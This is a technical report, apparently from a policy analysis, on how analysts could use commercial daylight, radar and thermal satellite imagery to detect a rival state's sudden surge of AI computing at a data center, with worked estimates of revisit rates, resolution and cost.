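A rival might try to fit in more chips, but modern AI racks are hard to transport and don't arrive a few at a time in delivery vans. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* describes liquid-cooled racks that weigh as much as an African elephant, for which Meta had to design a new kind of tug.

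The numbers here are invented to illustrate the traffic. If each rack draws 150 kilowatts and each truck carries four racks, 60 megawatts of new computing takes 400 racks and 100 trucks, or about seven trucks a day for two weeks. If each truck spends one hour at the loading dock during a ten-hour working day, a picture taken at a random moment in that day has a 52 percent chance of showing at least one of them. With one clear image a day, the analyst would find trucks at the dock on about seven days out of fourteen. That would stand out at a site where trucks normally appear one day in twenty.

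A satellite image would not show what the trucks were carrying. A truck full of server racks looks like a truck full of office furniture. Hardware deliveries are also routine, because operators regularly replace old servers and broken parts. Even a large delivery may be an ordinary upgrade, since AI companies buy new chips as fast as they can.

Chips delivered during a dash would probably arrive too late to help it. Epoch AI's estimates assume a lag of one quarter between the sale of chips and their use. Some of that lag passes before delivery, and a crew could work faster than usual, but racks delivered in the third week of a four-week dash would contribute little. A burst of trucks is more useful as a sign that a site will have greater capacity in the coming months.

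### Cars, guards and air defenses

More people might come to the site. Technicians would replace failed parts around the clock, and managers might want them nearby. But the researchers who run the dash can work remotely, and a large data center needs few people relative to its size. The change might be 20 extra cars overnight in a parking lot that holds hundreds. Repairs, inspections and construction also bring cars, and workers who arrive by bus don't add any.

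Guards are harder to spot than cars, because a person covers only a pixel or two even in the sharpest commercial images. An analyst would instead look for new fences, vehicle barriers, guard posts and military trucks. Air defenses would be easier to see, because launchers and radars are about as large as trucks and usually stand on open ground. Mobile units could arrive within hours or days, but a close-up of the data center might miss them if they set up at an airfield or on a hill several kilometers away.

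Air defenses are the strongest outward hint that a data center has become unusually important to the state, because few ordinary businesses receive them. They are still weak evidence of a dash. A government that expects sabotage under MAIM might defend all its large data centers, whatever the chips are used for, and a border crisis or terrorist threat could lead it to do the same. A government planning a dash might also deploy the defenses a year early, or decide that they would draw too much attention.

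### Visible changes and telling changes

The table ranks the six cases by how easily the analyst could notice them, assuming a good baseline, and by how strongly they would point to a dash once noticed. A rank of 1 is the highest in both columns. The rankings are judgments, and a site's history could change them. An operator could hold outward activity steady, and then even a large dash might produce none of these signs.

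| Change | Visibility | Specific to a dash | Time to appear | Likeliest innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines, generators or chillers added | 1: countable in daylight images for weeks | 4 | Days to weeks | Slow grid connection, heat wave, expansion |
| More staff, guards or air defenses | 2: launchers and barriers show, guards barely | 1 for air defenses, last for cars | Hours to days | Threats or a political crisis; repairs |
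| New chips by truck | 3: trucks show, their cargo does not | 5 | Days, with use often weeks later | Routine upgrade or replacement |
| Idle hall switched on | 4: heat from one building, with its neighbors for comparison | 3 | Hours if already tested | Scheduled opening |
| Partly used site driven to full load | 5: 75 MW spread over the whole site | 2 if sudden and sustained | Minutes to hours | New customers, ordinary training, hot weather |
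| Full chips moved from customers to research | 6: probably no trace | No sign to assess | Possibly never | Not applicable |

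## Daylight images from daily surveys and ordered close-ups

An ordinary daylight camera can record turbines, trucks and parked cars because they stand in the open. The analyst can get daylight images from surveys, with pixels 3 to 30 meters wide, or order close-ups, with pixels 30 to 50 centimeters wide.

### Free surveys

Two government programs, the American Landsat and the European Sentinel-2, provide their images for free. Landsat's pixels are 30 meters wide, and Sentinel-2's sharpest are 10 meters. *A Global Analysis of Sentinel-2A, Sentinel-2B and Landsat-8 Data Revisit Intervals* (2017) modeled the satellites' orbits to calculate how often they passed over each part of the globe in a year. At a typical place, the average interval between passes was 16 days for Landsat 8 alone, 3.7 days for the two Sentinel-2 satellites, and 2.9 days for all three together.

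The gaps vary widely around that average. At the typical place, the shortest gap between two passes during the year was 14 minutes and the longest was seven days, a quarter of the 28-day dash. These figures are only a rough guide, because both programs have since launched newer satellites and the model ignored cloud.

Pixel size is the bigger problem. Suppose the rival parks the seven turbines needed for 75 megawatts in a row 70 meters long and 16 meters wide. The row would cover the area of about one pixel in a Landsat image and about 11 in a Sentinel-2 image. Eleven pixels are enough to show that something in the yard has changed, but not what. Landsat's daylight images are therefore nearly useless at a finished site, although the satellites also carry a thermal sensor.

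### What "daily" means

The best-known commercial survey is PlanetScope, from the American company Planet. Its satellites, called Doves, take images with pixels about 3 meters across. The row of seven turbines would cover about 124 pixels. Planet says the fleet has photographed nearly all land almost daily since 2017.

In *A global analysis of the temporal availability of PlanetScope high spatial resolution*, Roy, Huang and colleagues (2021) measured how often Planet's satellites imaged the same place. They used all 175.8 million images that Planet made public between December 2019 and November 2020, when the fleet had 100 to 133 working satellites each month. For each of 4.7 million points on land, they calculated the average time between images. The median across the points was 30.3 hours. At that rate, the satellites would take about 22 images of the site during a 28-day dash, some of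 them cloudy.

The count leaves out images that Planet could not match to the ground, usually because of cloud, and so did not release. It includes cloudy images that Planet could match. The 30.3 hours is therefore longer than the time between passes and shorter than the time between clear views. About 9 percent of the points, most of them in Greenland and Antarctica, had no images.

Planet has since replaced the whole fleet with SuperDoves, a newer model whose images each cover more than twice the area of the original Dove's. It launched 36 in November 2025 and had shipped another 18 to the launch site by early September 2026. Planet only "aspires to" daily coverage of land, because the atmosphere, scheduling and orbit problems get in the way (Machado, 2026, in Planet's help article *Does Planet publish daily imagery?*).

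The Doves also need the sun to be more than 10 degrees above the horizon. At 10:15 in the morning in late December, the sun is lower than that everywhere north of about 53 degrees latitude, which includes all of Scandinavia. A site there could go without survey images for weeks.

Daily images are also taken at about the same time each day. Roy and colleagues found that the three generations of satellites then flying most often passed at 10:03, 10:16 and 10:29 local time. For each generation, 90 percent of the images fell within a window of 90 to 133 minutes, depending on the generation. If the present fleet passes at similar times, a rival could avoid most of the survey by holding its trucks back from about 9:00 to 11:30. The hundred trucks of chips in the earlier example could all unload in the afternoon.

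### What each pixel size shows at a finished site

The table compares what daylight images of each sharpness would show of the six changes that a dash might cause. The entries are for a clear sky and a good baseline.

| Change | Sentinel-2, 10 m | PlanetScope, 3 m | Close-up, 30 to 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chips change jobs | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Partly used site goes to full load | Nothing | Probably nothing | At most a hint from fans or vapor |
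| Idle hall starts up | Nothing | Perhaps a fuller parking lot | Cars and crews; the same hints, from one building |
| Turbines, generators or chillers arrive | A row as a change in brightness | A row clearly, a single unit doubtfully | Units the analyst can count |
| Chips arrive by truck | Nothing reliable | Sometimes a streak at the dock | Trucks, but not their cargo |
| Staff, guards or air defenses arrive | Large areas of cleared ground | Cleared ground and large groups of vehicles | Cars, fences, barriers and launchers |

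Cars are too small to pick out individually in PlanetScope images. A car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide covers about 8 square meters, less than a single pixel, which covers 9. If 20 extra cars park in a lot with room for 300, they cover about 2 percent of its area. The lot might look slightly darker or brighter, but rain would also change its brightness.

A truck is near the limit of what the survey can detect. It is five pixels long but less than one pixel wide, so each pixel mixes the truck with the ground beside it. A white trailer on dark asphalt may still be visible, while a gray one on concrete may not be. The survey is reliable only for changes that cover dozens of pixels and stay in place for several days, such as a row of turbines or a newly cleared patch of ground.

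Close-ups remove most of these doubts, but they do not help with the first two rows.

### Who sells close-ups

Vantor, formerly Maxar, has six WorldView Legion imaging satellites, launched between May 2024 and February 2025, and four older ones. According to *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024), a guide from the reseller European Space Imaging, the Legions have 30-centimeter pixels, and Vantor plans two more for 2027. Airbus sells equally sharp images from its two Pléiades Neo satellites.

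Planet has two fleets for close-ups, SkySat and Pelican. UP42's *Planet*, a listing on an online marketplace for satellite images, offers images with 50-centimeter pixels, taken to order by 15 SkySats and 7 Pelicans. Planet (2026) counted ten Pelicans in orbit after a July launch, including a technology demonstrator. Later in 2026, it planned to start launching a second generation with pixels of about 30 centimeters. In August, Planet renewed a contract with a large AI developer that uses Pelican images to follow the construction of data centers and chip factories around the world.

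BlackSky's newest satellites, the Gen-3 series, take images with 35-centimeter pixels. The company put the fourth into service in March (BlackSky, 2026). In BlackSky's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive said two more were due to launch in the third quarter and the company still planned to have eight in orbit by the end of the year. Images from BlackSky's older Gen-2 satellites have pixels of roughly a meter, which show trucks and turbines but blur smaller equipment.

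### Advertised and realistic revisits

Sellers usually advertise the maximum number of passes a fleet can make. Vantor lists 15 passes a day, but European Space Imaging says "up to" 15 and only "in some locations". UP42 lists nine a day for SkySat and Pelican together. BlackSky advertises "hourly revisit" on its Gen-3 product page, but in March it described Gen-3 monitoring as daily and used "hourly" only for Gen-2.

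UP42's *Pléiades Neo* and the European Space Agency both list two passes a day for the Pléiades Neo satellites, but Airbus' *Optical Satellite Imagery* (2024) lists "daily, anywhere".

A simple formula gives a more realistic number for a given latitude:

Daylight passes per day = laps per day × width of the strip within view ÷ length of the latitude circle

This estimate applies to satellites in Sun-synchronous orbits, which cross each latitude once in daylight on every lap. The example site is at 40 degrees north, where the circle of latitude is about 30,700 kilometers long. A SkySat flies at 500 kilometers and makes about 15 laps a day. If it can look up to 30 degrees to either side, it can photograph anything in a strip about 590 kilometers wide. Multiplying the laps by the strip width and dividing by the length of the circle gives 0.29 passes a day, or one every three to four days. Fifteen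 SkySats and seven lower-flying Pelicans together make about six passes a day.

The two Pléiades Neo satellites fly higher and have a wider view, but together they make only about 0.7 passes a day. Even at the steepest angle UP42 lists, they make about 1.25, which is much closer to Airbus's "daily" than to the others' "twice a day".

The calculation differs for four of the Legions because their orbits reach only 45 degrees north and south. Near those limits, their tracks run almost east to west, so they spend a lot of time close to 40 degrees latitude. Each passes within 30 degrees of overhead about 1.6 times a day, and on average half of those passes are in daylight. Together, the four make about three daylight passes a day. The other two Legions and the four older satellites add about two.

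| Fleet | Satellites | Pixel width | Advertised passes per day | Estimated daylight passes per day at 40° north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vantor | 10, including 6 Legions | 30 cm for the Legions | Up to 15 | About 5 |
| Airbus Pléiades Neo | 2 | 30 cm | 1 or 2 | 0.7 |
| Planet SkySat and Pelican | 22 on sale | 50 cm | 9 | About 6 |
| BlackSky Gen-3 | 4 in March 2026, 8 planned by year-end | 35 cm | "Daily" or "hourly" | About 1, if "daily" is right |

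Even these estimates count only chances to take an image, and the operator may not use a given chance for this customer. The cameras photograph strips 6 to 14 kilometers wide, so a satellite over a crowded region has to skip most of the places it could photograph. Operators therefore ask ordinary customers to be quite flexible about timing. Planet requires its flexible orders to run for at least 14 days. An order for Pléiades Neo through UP42 can skip a feasibility study only if, among other conditions, the customer accepts an image from any time in a window of at least 30 days, which is longer than the dash.

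The image may arrive well before the window ends, and customers who pay more can reserve a particular time. A government with priority contracts at several companies could probably count on at least one attempt a day at 40 degrees north. A customer with ordinary orders should expect one every few days, or less often where many others want pictures.

### Viewing angle

Operators can image a site more often if they accept slanted views. Planet gives a SkySat's revisit interval as 28 days if it looks only straight down and less than a week if it can also look to the side.

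Images taken at an angle are less sharp. From a Legion satellite's altitude, a camera that produces 30-centimeter pixels when looking straight down produces pixels of about 35 by 42 centimeters when looking 30 degrees to the side, and about 44 by 69 centimeters at 45 degrees. The small fans on a chiller, which are barely visible in the best images, disappear at 45 degrees.

The building also hides some of the ground. In the 30-degree view, a data hall 15 meters tall hides a strip nearly 10 meters wide along its far side, where generators and chillers often stand. If Monday's image is taken from the east and Tuesday's from the west, a row of generators can seem to appear overnight. The analyst should compare images taken from similar angles, so some of the day's passes are less useful than others.

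### Time of day

Several fleets pass overhead at nearly the same time of day. Pléiades Neo and two of the Legion satellites pass at about 10:30 in the morning, shortly after PlanetScope's busiest period. More satellites on this schedule give the analyst more pictures of the same morning, but they would still miss a truck that arrives at three in the afternoon and leaves before the next morning's passes.

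With one pass a day, a change that happens at a random moment is first photographed 12 hours later on average. Six passes spread evenly around the clock would cut that wait to 2 hours, but a daylight camera cannot use the ones at night. If all six fall between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., the average wait is 8.4 hours, because most changes happen during the 20-hour gap between one day's last pass and the next day's first. Spreading the six passes evenly over a 12-hour day would cut the average to 3.6 hours.

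Satellites in 45-degree orbits help because the time of day at which they pass over shifts from week to week. According to the guide, this variation applies only between 45 degrees north and south. Memphis, Abilene and most of China are far enough south to benefit, but a data center in Sweden would not be. European Space Imaging suggests that the Legions could photograph deer in Scotland in the early morning and evening, but all of Scotland lies north of 54 degrees.

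### What the images cost

Planet charges for PlanetScope images in credits, and newer images cost more. On one plan in Planet's *Monitoring Credits Overview*, an image less than 18 hours old costs 450 credits per square kilometer, nine times as much as a month-old image. Old images are fine for a baseline, so the analyst needs to pay the higher rate only for current ones. The minimum charge is for one square kilometer, so the analyst doesn't need to buy images of the surrounding land.

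UP42 lists starting prices for close-ups in credits, at 100 to the euro. A new image from Planet's SkySat or Pelican satellites, covering 5 by 5 kilometers, starts at €290. Airbus's Pléiades Neo starts at €26 per square kilometer with a minimum charge for 100 square kilometers, so an image of even a small campus costs at least €2,600. Rush orders cost more. At the starting prices, one image a day through a 28-day dash would cost about €8,100 from Planet or €73,000 from Airbus, if the operators could supply daily images at those prices.

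A government could watch many sites this way. At €290 an image, daily close-ups of all 75 campuses in Epoch AI's public record would cost about €8 million a year. Even at several times that price, the satellites' crowded schedules and the analysts' time would probably limit coverage before money did.

### When a survey image triggers a close-up

Companies that sell both kinds of image encourage customers to combine them, which Planet calls "tip and cue". Survey satellites photograph the site every day or so, and software or an analyst compares each new image with earlier ones. If something has changed, the analyst orders a close-up to find out what it is.

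The method suits someone who is watching thousands of places and expects little to happen at most of them. It works for the row of turbines, but more slowly than a standing order for one close-up a day. If crews set the turbines down at a random time, the first survey image comes about 15 hours later on average, at around 10:15 in the morning. With the 6-hour delivery time used earlier, it reaches the analyst after four in the afternoon. If the close-up satellite passes at 10:30, it has already passed that day, so it takes its picture the next morning, about 39 hours after the turbines arrived. The standing order would have recorded them after 12 hours on average, without the survey.

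The changes that never trigger an order for a close-up matter more than the delay. Twenty cars, one rented chiller or a truck at the dock in the afternoon would probably leave the survey image looking normal, so the analyst would have no reason to order the close-up that could show them. A hall that starts up without new equipment outside would also go unnoticed, even if a close-up might have shown crews and cars.

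An analyst can make the trigger sensitive enough that a change of only a few pixels leads to an order, but shadows, snow and wet pavement would then cause many false alarms. Ten false alarms at €290 each would cost only €2,900, so the time analysts spend on them would be the greater burden.

For a short list of known sites, it makes more sense to order close-ups every day and use the survey to fill the gaps. The survey also covers the land outside the close-up's frame, where a rival might put turbines or air defenses. Its long, regular series of images, taken at nearly the same hour, helps the analyst tell a seasonal change from a new one.

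Planet's next survey fleet could make the trigger faster and more sensitive. Pashankar (2025), in Bloomberg's *Planet Labs to Launch Satellites Promising Images in an Hour*, reported that the company planned about 40 satellites called Owls over the next few years, with a test launch in late 2026. They would take sharper images than the present survey, and AI would analyze them within an hour. The launches listed in Planet's September 2026 results did not include an Owl, so an analyst cannot yet plan around the new fleet.

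If an Owl's pixels were one meter wide, a car would cover about eight of them instead of less than one, and a truck at the dock would be easy to notice. An alert at 11:15 a.m. would also leave time for a close-up that afternoon, if a satellite was due to pass.

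## Radar images through cloud and at night

At any moment, cloud and darkness hide about 75 percent of the Earth's surface from daylight cameras, according to *Doing Battle with the Sun* (2024), a paper on operating the radar satellites of the American company Capella Space. Radar works through both, so an analyst can use almost every pass over a site, but radar images do not show heat.

### From pulse to image

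Most radar satellites that take close-ups transmit microwaves with a wavelength of about 3 centimeters. Cloud droplets are more than a thousand times smaller, so the waves pass through almost unaffected, although a violent downpour can weaken them. An image takes four steps:

1. The satellite points its antenna to one side of its track and sends out thousands of pulses a second.
2. Each pulse spreads over several kilometers of ground. Echoes from nearer objects arrive first, so the delay gives the distance to each object.
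3. A single pulse can't show where an object lies along the track, because the beam is about 6 kilometers wide when it reaches the ground. The satellite therefore keeps sending pulses as it flies, and software combines the echoes as if one enormous antenna had received them. Detail of 25 centimeters takes about five seconds of flight, which creates a virtual antenna 40 kilometers long. This is the "synthetic aperture" in synthetic aperture radar, or SAR.
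4. The software produces a grid of cells. Each cell has a brightness, which is the strength of the echo, and a phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo came back.

How finely the radar can separate objects by distance depends on its bandwidth, the range of frequencies in each pulse:

Smallest separation = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

A radar with a bandwidth of 300 megahertz can tell apart objects 50 centimeters from each other, and one with 1,200 megahertz can tell apart objects 12.5 centimeters from each other. These distances are measured along the radar's slanted line of sight, so the equivalent distances on the ground are somewhat larger.

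Brightness depends mainly on shape and material. Smooth asphalt reflects the pulse away from the satellite, as a mirror would, and looks black. Gravel and grass scatter some of the pulse back. Metal reflects strongly, and a right-angled corner returns the pulse in the direction it came from. Three metal plates with one-meter edges, joined in a corner that faces the satellite, return as much energy as a metal ball 75 meters across. Generators, chillers and substations have many smaller corners, so they appear as clusters of bright points on dark ground. A rival could set out cheap metal reflectors to hide the equipment beside them.

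### Why the images look strange

A radar image positions objects by their distance from the satellite, which misplaces anything tall. The edge of a roof is closer to the satellite than the foot of the wall below it, so it appears shifted toward the satellite. If the radar looks down at 30 degrees from the vertical, the near edge of a 15-meter data hall's roof appears 26 meters out in the yard, overlapping any chillers there. On the far side, the hall casts a radar shadow about 9 meters long, from which no echo returns. An image from the opposite direction shows the yard more clearly, except for the 9 meters closest to the wall, which are then in shadow.

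Moving objects also appear in the wrong place. A truck driving toward the satellite's track at 36 kilometers an hour can appear roughly 400 meters from the road it is on.

The whole image is also grainy, because the echoes from small objects within a cell reinforce or cancel each other by chance. Averaging four versions of the image halves the grain but makes the picture less sharp. The European Space Agency (ESA) lists close-ups from the Finnish company ICEYE at a resolution of 1 meter on the ground, although the radar can separate points 25 centimeters apart along the track. At 1 meter, the reference truck is 16 cells long and about 3 wide.

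### Comparing brightness

The simplest way to find a change is to compare the brightness of two radar images taken from similar angles. If crews park turbines on bare asphalt, dark pixels become bright. *GRASP EARTH* (2022), which describes a program for this kind of comparison, gives the example of Tokyo's Olympic village. The average echo there grew stronger between September 2016 and March 2017, which suggested that construction had begun.

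No radar study of a working data center appears to have been published. The Federation of American Scientists used only daylight images for Ajman and Colossus. The closest study may be *Detecting the Presence of Vehicles and Equipment in SAR Imagery* (2020), which followed a fracking well, where crews bring in heavy equipment for a limited time. It measured the contrast within each radar image, which rises when metal objects stand on bare ground. Over two years, the contrast tended to be higher when the site was busy. Activity spiked from December 2017 to September 2018, which resembled the drilling and fracturing phase.

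Activity at a data center would be harder to detect, because the busy period at the well lasted almost ten times as long as a 28-day dash. A well site is also fairly empty between jobs, while a data center's yard is full of metal all year, so a few extra vehicles would change the contrast much less.

### Comparing phase

Coherent change detection compares the phase of two radar images and can reveal disturbances that leave the brightness unchanged. In an image of a gravel yard, each cell covers many stones, whose echoes add up to a single phase. If nothing moves, a second pass from the same position records the same pattern of phases. A truck driving over the gravel between passes shifts the stones by a few millimeters and scrambles the pattern without changing the gravel's brightness. Fresh digging and moved objects have the same effect.

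Software measures the match over small patches of the image:

Coherence = |Σ(A × B\*)| ÷ √(Σ|A|² × Σ|B|²)

A and B are the values of the same cell in the two images, each combining brightness and phase, and B\* is B with its phase reversed. The sums run over all cells in the patch. A coherence of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. In a standard model, at a wavelength of 3 centimeters, random shifts of about 2 millimeters along the line of sight lower the coherence to 0.72, and shifts of 5 millimeters to 0.13.

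The method requires both images to include the phase. ICEYE's brightness-only files leave it out, so an archive of those files is useless for this purpose. The satellite must also look from the same side and fly almost the same path each time. For a radar with a bandwidth of 300 megahertz that looks down at 30 degrees, the match between the images drops by almost a tenth if the two paths are 1 kilometer apart, and disappears completely at about 12 kilometers.

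Most of a large fleet's passes therefore can't be compared this way. ESA says ICEYE's satellites repeat their ground tracks every 1 to 22 days, depending on the satellite. A satellite that repeats daily could provide 28 matching images during the dash, while one on a 22-day cycle would provide one or two.

Weather between the passes can spoil the comparison too. Wind moves grass and branches much more than 5 millimeters, so planted areas look disturbed in nearly every pair. Rain shifts loose soil and leaves puddles, which can lower the coherence of all the unpaved ground and hide a truck's tracks. Fresh snow does the same. Cloudy places, where the analyst most needs radar, also tend to be rainy, so the phase comparison will often fail there even though the brightness comparison works. Smooth asphalt returns such a weak echo that noise can obscure the phase.

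A longer gap between images also gives ordinary traffic more time to disturb the gravel. Suppose, as before, that routine maintenance brings trucks into the yard on one day in twenty. The chance that trucks come between two images is 5 percent if the images are a day apart and 46 percent if they are 12 days apart. After a 12-day gap, disturbed gravel would therefore be weak evidence of a dash.

After international monitoring of Iran's nuclear program ended in October 2025, ICEYE's satellites, flying a repeating track, took daily images of nine Iranian sites that US and Israeli strikes had damaged, according to isstracker.pl's *As satellite imagery evolves, its role in operations comes into view*. An analyst would want similar coverage of a rival's data centers.

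### The radar fleets

ICEYE has launched far more radar satellites than the other companies here. It launched three more on December 4, 2026, bringing its total to 87 (Kwiatkowski (2026), in *Polsko-fiński gigant kosmiczny powiększa swoją flotę na orbicie*). Two are for ICEYE's own fleet, and the third is for CHORUS, a system the Canadian company MDA Space expects to put into service in 2027. ICEYE builds 50 satellites a year and plans to build 100 in 2027.

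A customer can't order images from all 87 satellites. In July, when the count was 76, ICEYE (2026) said its latest launch included satellites for dedicated national missions. Satellites in low orbits also last only a few years. An active sun has thickened the upper atmosphere, which drags Capella's satellites down faster.

Radar also works at night, so the number of passes is double what the method for daylight satellites gives. ICEYE (2025) says its fourth-generation satellites can take sharp images within an area 400 kilometers wide. If that is the full width, each satellite passes within range of the example site about 0.4 times a day. Twenty available satellites would make about eight passes a day, or one every three hours on average. ESA still lists a mean revisit time of 20 hours at the equator, but this figure probably dates from when the fleet was much smaller.

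| Fleet | Satellites | Finest resolution | Passes at 40° north |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEYE | 87 launched, fewer available | 16 cm | About 8 a day for every 20 available (estimate) |
| Capella | On the order of ten launched | 25 cm | 2 to 15 a day, by the company's figures for all latitudes |
| Umbra | On the order of ten launched | 16 cm | About 4 a day if ten are working (estimate) |
| Sentinel-1 | Normally 2 | 5 by 20 m | About one every two days (estimate) |

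Capella Space's *Amplify Intelligence*, the source of Capella's figures, describes the passes as "revisit opportunities". As with daylight satellites, the company may use an opportunity for another customer. NASA says its researchers can use an archive of more than 30,000 Capella images taken since 2020. Spread over the whole world, these are too few for an analyst to count on a good series of any one data center. Umbra, another American company, publishes free, regularly updated image series of more than twenty places, which an analyst could use for practice.

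Sentinel-1 is a European government program that provides free images. Each satellite repeats its track every 12 days, and two can share a track so that matching images come every 6 days. At that rate, the program would provide four or five images during the dash if it collected them on every pass. Its steady schedule makes it useful for a baseline, but each resolution cell covers 100 square meters, more than twice the area of a truck.

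ICEYE announced its fifth generation of radar satellites on November 16, 2026. Their resolution will be as fine as 11 centimeters for governments and 16 centimeters for everyone else, according to Fox and Lion's *ICEYE Gen5 radar satellite images down to 11 cm* (2026). The 11-centimeter resolution requires a bandwidth of 1,800 megahertz and depends on international radio rules. For watching a known site, the satellites' orbit control may matter more than their resolution, because each will be able to pass over the same place every day from the same angle. A government could have its own system running within 12 months of signing a contract, so it would have to sign well before a dash.

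### What radar could register of a dash

Radar works best for detecting new equipment. At a resolution of 1 meter, the row of seven turbines from the earlier example would cover about 1,100 cells, and each turbine would appear as its own cluster of bright points. The analyst could probably count them in the first image, day or night. In a Sentinel-1 image, the row would cover about 11 cells, enough to notice a change but not to count the turbines. Identifying equipment is harder because a generator and a shipping container are both metal boxes, so the analyst would want a daylight close-up once the sky cleared. If the crews also dug trenches or leveled ground, a phase comparison could reveal the work within a day in dry weather.

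Radar can easily detect trucks parked in the open, but it can't identify their cargo. In the earlier example of chip deliveries, one image during the working day has a 52 percent chance of showing a truck at the dock. Three radar images at unrelated times that day would raise the chance to 89 percent, provided the building did not obscure the dock. Unloading in the afternoon would not reliably avoid being imaged, because ICEYE's satellites pass at many hours. Trucks that have already left may leave a trace on gravel, but seldom on the pavement around a loading dock.

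Parked cars appear as small bright spots, so a fuller parking lot could be visible at night. People are too small and reflect too little to show up. Missile launchers and vehicle barriers are clearly visible, and comparing the phase of two images may reveal newly dug positions around them. An air-defense radar that transmits on the satellite's frequencies can leave stripes across the image. Open-source analysts have located American Patriot batteries from such stripes in Sentinel-1 images.

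When an idle hall starts up, the most visible signs would again be cars and equipment, but the fans might provide another. A fan that stays still between two passes should return a similar phase both times, while one that has run in between will not. If a whole row of fans loses coherence on the same day, it could mean that the hall has started, although wind can turn idle fans too. There seems to be no public test of this at a data center, and at best it would show that the fans had turned, without giving their speed.

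Measuring the speed would require much finer detail. The Space Review points out that a satellite can detect motion too small for the eye to see if it keeps its radar pointed at a target for a few extra seconds. A machine casing that shakes by 1 millimeter, 15 times a second, would produce faint copies about 20 meters away on either side in the image, each about 4 percent as bright as the original. An analyst could calculate the vibration rate from the spacing. But a well-maintained chiller shakes by less than a tenth of a millimeter, so its copies would be at least a hundred times fainter and would be lost among the other echoes in a crowded yard.

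Radar is therefore of little use for detecting when a partly used site goes to full load. Extra heat barely changes the echo from a chiller, and radar pulses pass through the vapor above a cooling tower much as they pass through cloud. Radar images would also look the same before and after chips already running at full load switch from serving customers to research.

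## Measuring activity from heat, vapor and exhaust

A data center has to give off heat in proportion to the power it draws. Thermal images record some of this heat, while daylight and radar images record none. Scher and Thiergart suggest using thermal images to detect data centers in use, because constant computing and cooling may keep a site within a narrow range of temperatures all day. They rate the method as highly feasible and less than a year from ready. Baker and colleagues suggest using infrared images to find hidden data centers, especially alongside inspections. Both proposals are about whether a data center exists or is running. An analyst watching for a dash has the harder task of noticing that a running site has become busier.

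### Warm air and warm surfaces

A thermal sensor registers warm surfaces, but a data center gets rid of its heat mainly through moving air or evaporating water. Suppose the example site has 200 air-cooled chillers, each 12 meters long and 2.5 meters wide and able to remove 1.5 megawatts. Warming a cubic meter of air by 1 degree Celsius takes about 1,200 joules, so:

Temperature rise of the air = heat ÷ (1,200 × airflow)

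At 210 megawatts, with the fans moving 17,500 cubic meters of air a second, the air leaves 10 degrees warmer than it arrived. The sensor mainly detects the grilles, coils and casings that the air has warmed, because clear air itself is nearly transparent at the wavelengths the sensor uses.

Those surfaces radiate only a tiny part of the heat, so the analyst has to infer the rest. Near room temperature, a square meter radiates about 6 watts more for each degree it warms. If all 6,000 square meters of chillers warmed by 3.6 degrees, they would radiate about 130 kilowatts more, which is less than 0.2 percent of 75 megawatts.

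The roof of the data hall is even less informative. A well-insulated roof of 100,000 square meters might let through 0.3 megawatts of heat, and that amount barely changes during a dash because the operator keeps the air inside at a steady temperature. At midday, a dark roof of that size would absorb about 77 megawatts of sunlight, slightly more than the dash adds.

### Would 75 megawatts be visible?

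The dash raises the site's load from 210 to 285 megawatts. How much its surfaces warm depends on how the cooling system responds. If the fans keep moving the same amount of air, the air leaves 13.6 degrees warmer than it entered, up from 10. If they move 36 percent more air, the rise stays at 10 degrees and no surface gets warmer.

The operator might also have been running 140 chillers at full capacity, with 60 switched off. For the dash, it would then switch on 50 more, which would each warm by about 10 degrees while the other 150 stayed the same. The analyst would learn far more from counting the warm units than from averaging the temperature of the whole site.

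The table gives the change in a 3.5-meter pixel, like those of SatVu's HotSat satellites, and in one of Landsat's 100-meter thermal pixels. It assumes that a chiller fills at most 70 percent of a HotSat pixel's width and that chillers cover 10 percent of each Landsat pixel along the halls.

| Response to 75 MW more | Change at the surface | In a 3.5 m pixel | In a 100 m pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same airflow, hotter air | 3.6 °C on all 200 chillers | 2.5 °C | 0.4 °C |
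| Faster fans on every chiller | None | None | None |
| 50 more chillers, spread over the site | 10 °C on those 50 | 7 °C | 0.25 °C |
| 50 chillers start up at one idle hall | 10 °C on those 50 | 7 °C | 1 °C |

Operators have a good reason to choose faster fans. A fan's airflow is proportional to its speed, but the power it needs rises with the cube of the speed. Running all 200 chillers with their fans at 70 percent speed moves as much air as running 140 at full speed, for about half the fan power. A site run this way has no idle chillers for an analyst to count, and during the dash its fans speed up to 95 percent.

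Some evidence suggests that counting active units can work where they do switch on and off. *The Urban Observatory* (2019) describes a ground-based infrared camera that recorded individual building vents switching on and off across a city skyline. But that camera could watch the same vents continuously, while HotSat-2 can record video for only up to 60 seconds, according to SatNews, which is probably too short to catch a chiller starting or stopping. A chiller is also narrower than one of HotSat-2's pixels, so the analyst might see that part of a row is warm but be unable to count the units in it. Large cooling towers are easier to count because a fan 5.5 meters across, like those at Google's Omaha site, covers about two pixels.

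### The transformers may be a better thermometer

If the site takes its power from the grid, all of it passes through the substation's transformers, which waste a little as heat. Most of that waste grows with the square of the load, so a 36 percent increase in load raises it by 84 percent. Engineers estimate the temperature of a transformer's oil with a formula like this one:

Oil's rise above air temperature = rated rise × ((1 + R × K²) ÷ (1 + R))^0.8

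K is the load as a fraction of the transformer's rating, and R is the ratio of load-dependent losses at full load to constant losses. Suppose the site's transformers are rated for 400 megawatts in total, R is 6 and the rated rise is 50 degrees. At 210 megawatts, the oil would be about 23 degrees warmer than the air, and at 285 megawatts it would be about 32 degrees warmer. The outside of the tank would warm by less than the oil's 9 degrees, perhaps by 5.

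That is twice what the chillers would show in a 3.5-meter pixel if their airflow stayed the same, and faster chiller fans would not reduce it. A large transformer with its radiators covers about five such pixels, but its own fans can switch on and hold the temperature down. The method also fails if the substation is indoors, serves other customers, or supplies only part of the site's power because gas turbines supply the rest.

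### Sun, weather and shiny metal

The chillers' surfaces follow the temperature of the outside air, so a night that is 5 degrees warmer raises them by about 5 degrees without any change in load. The analyst has to subtract the air temperature, which may come from a weather station some distance away. Wind cools the casings by varying amounts. Moisture in the atmosphere absorbs some of the radiation on its way up. A rough error for the average temperature of all the chillers is:

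Total error = √(air² + wind² + atmosphere² + sensor noise² ÷ number of pixels)

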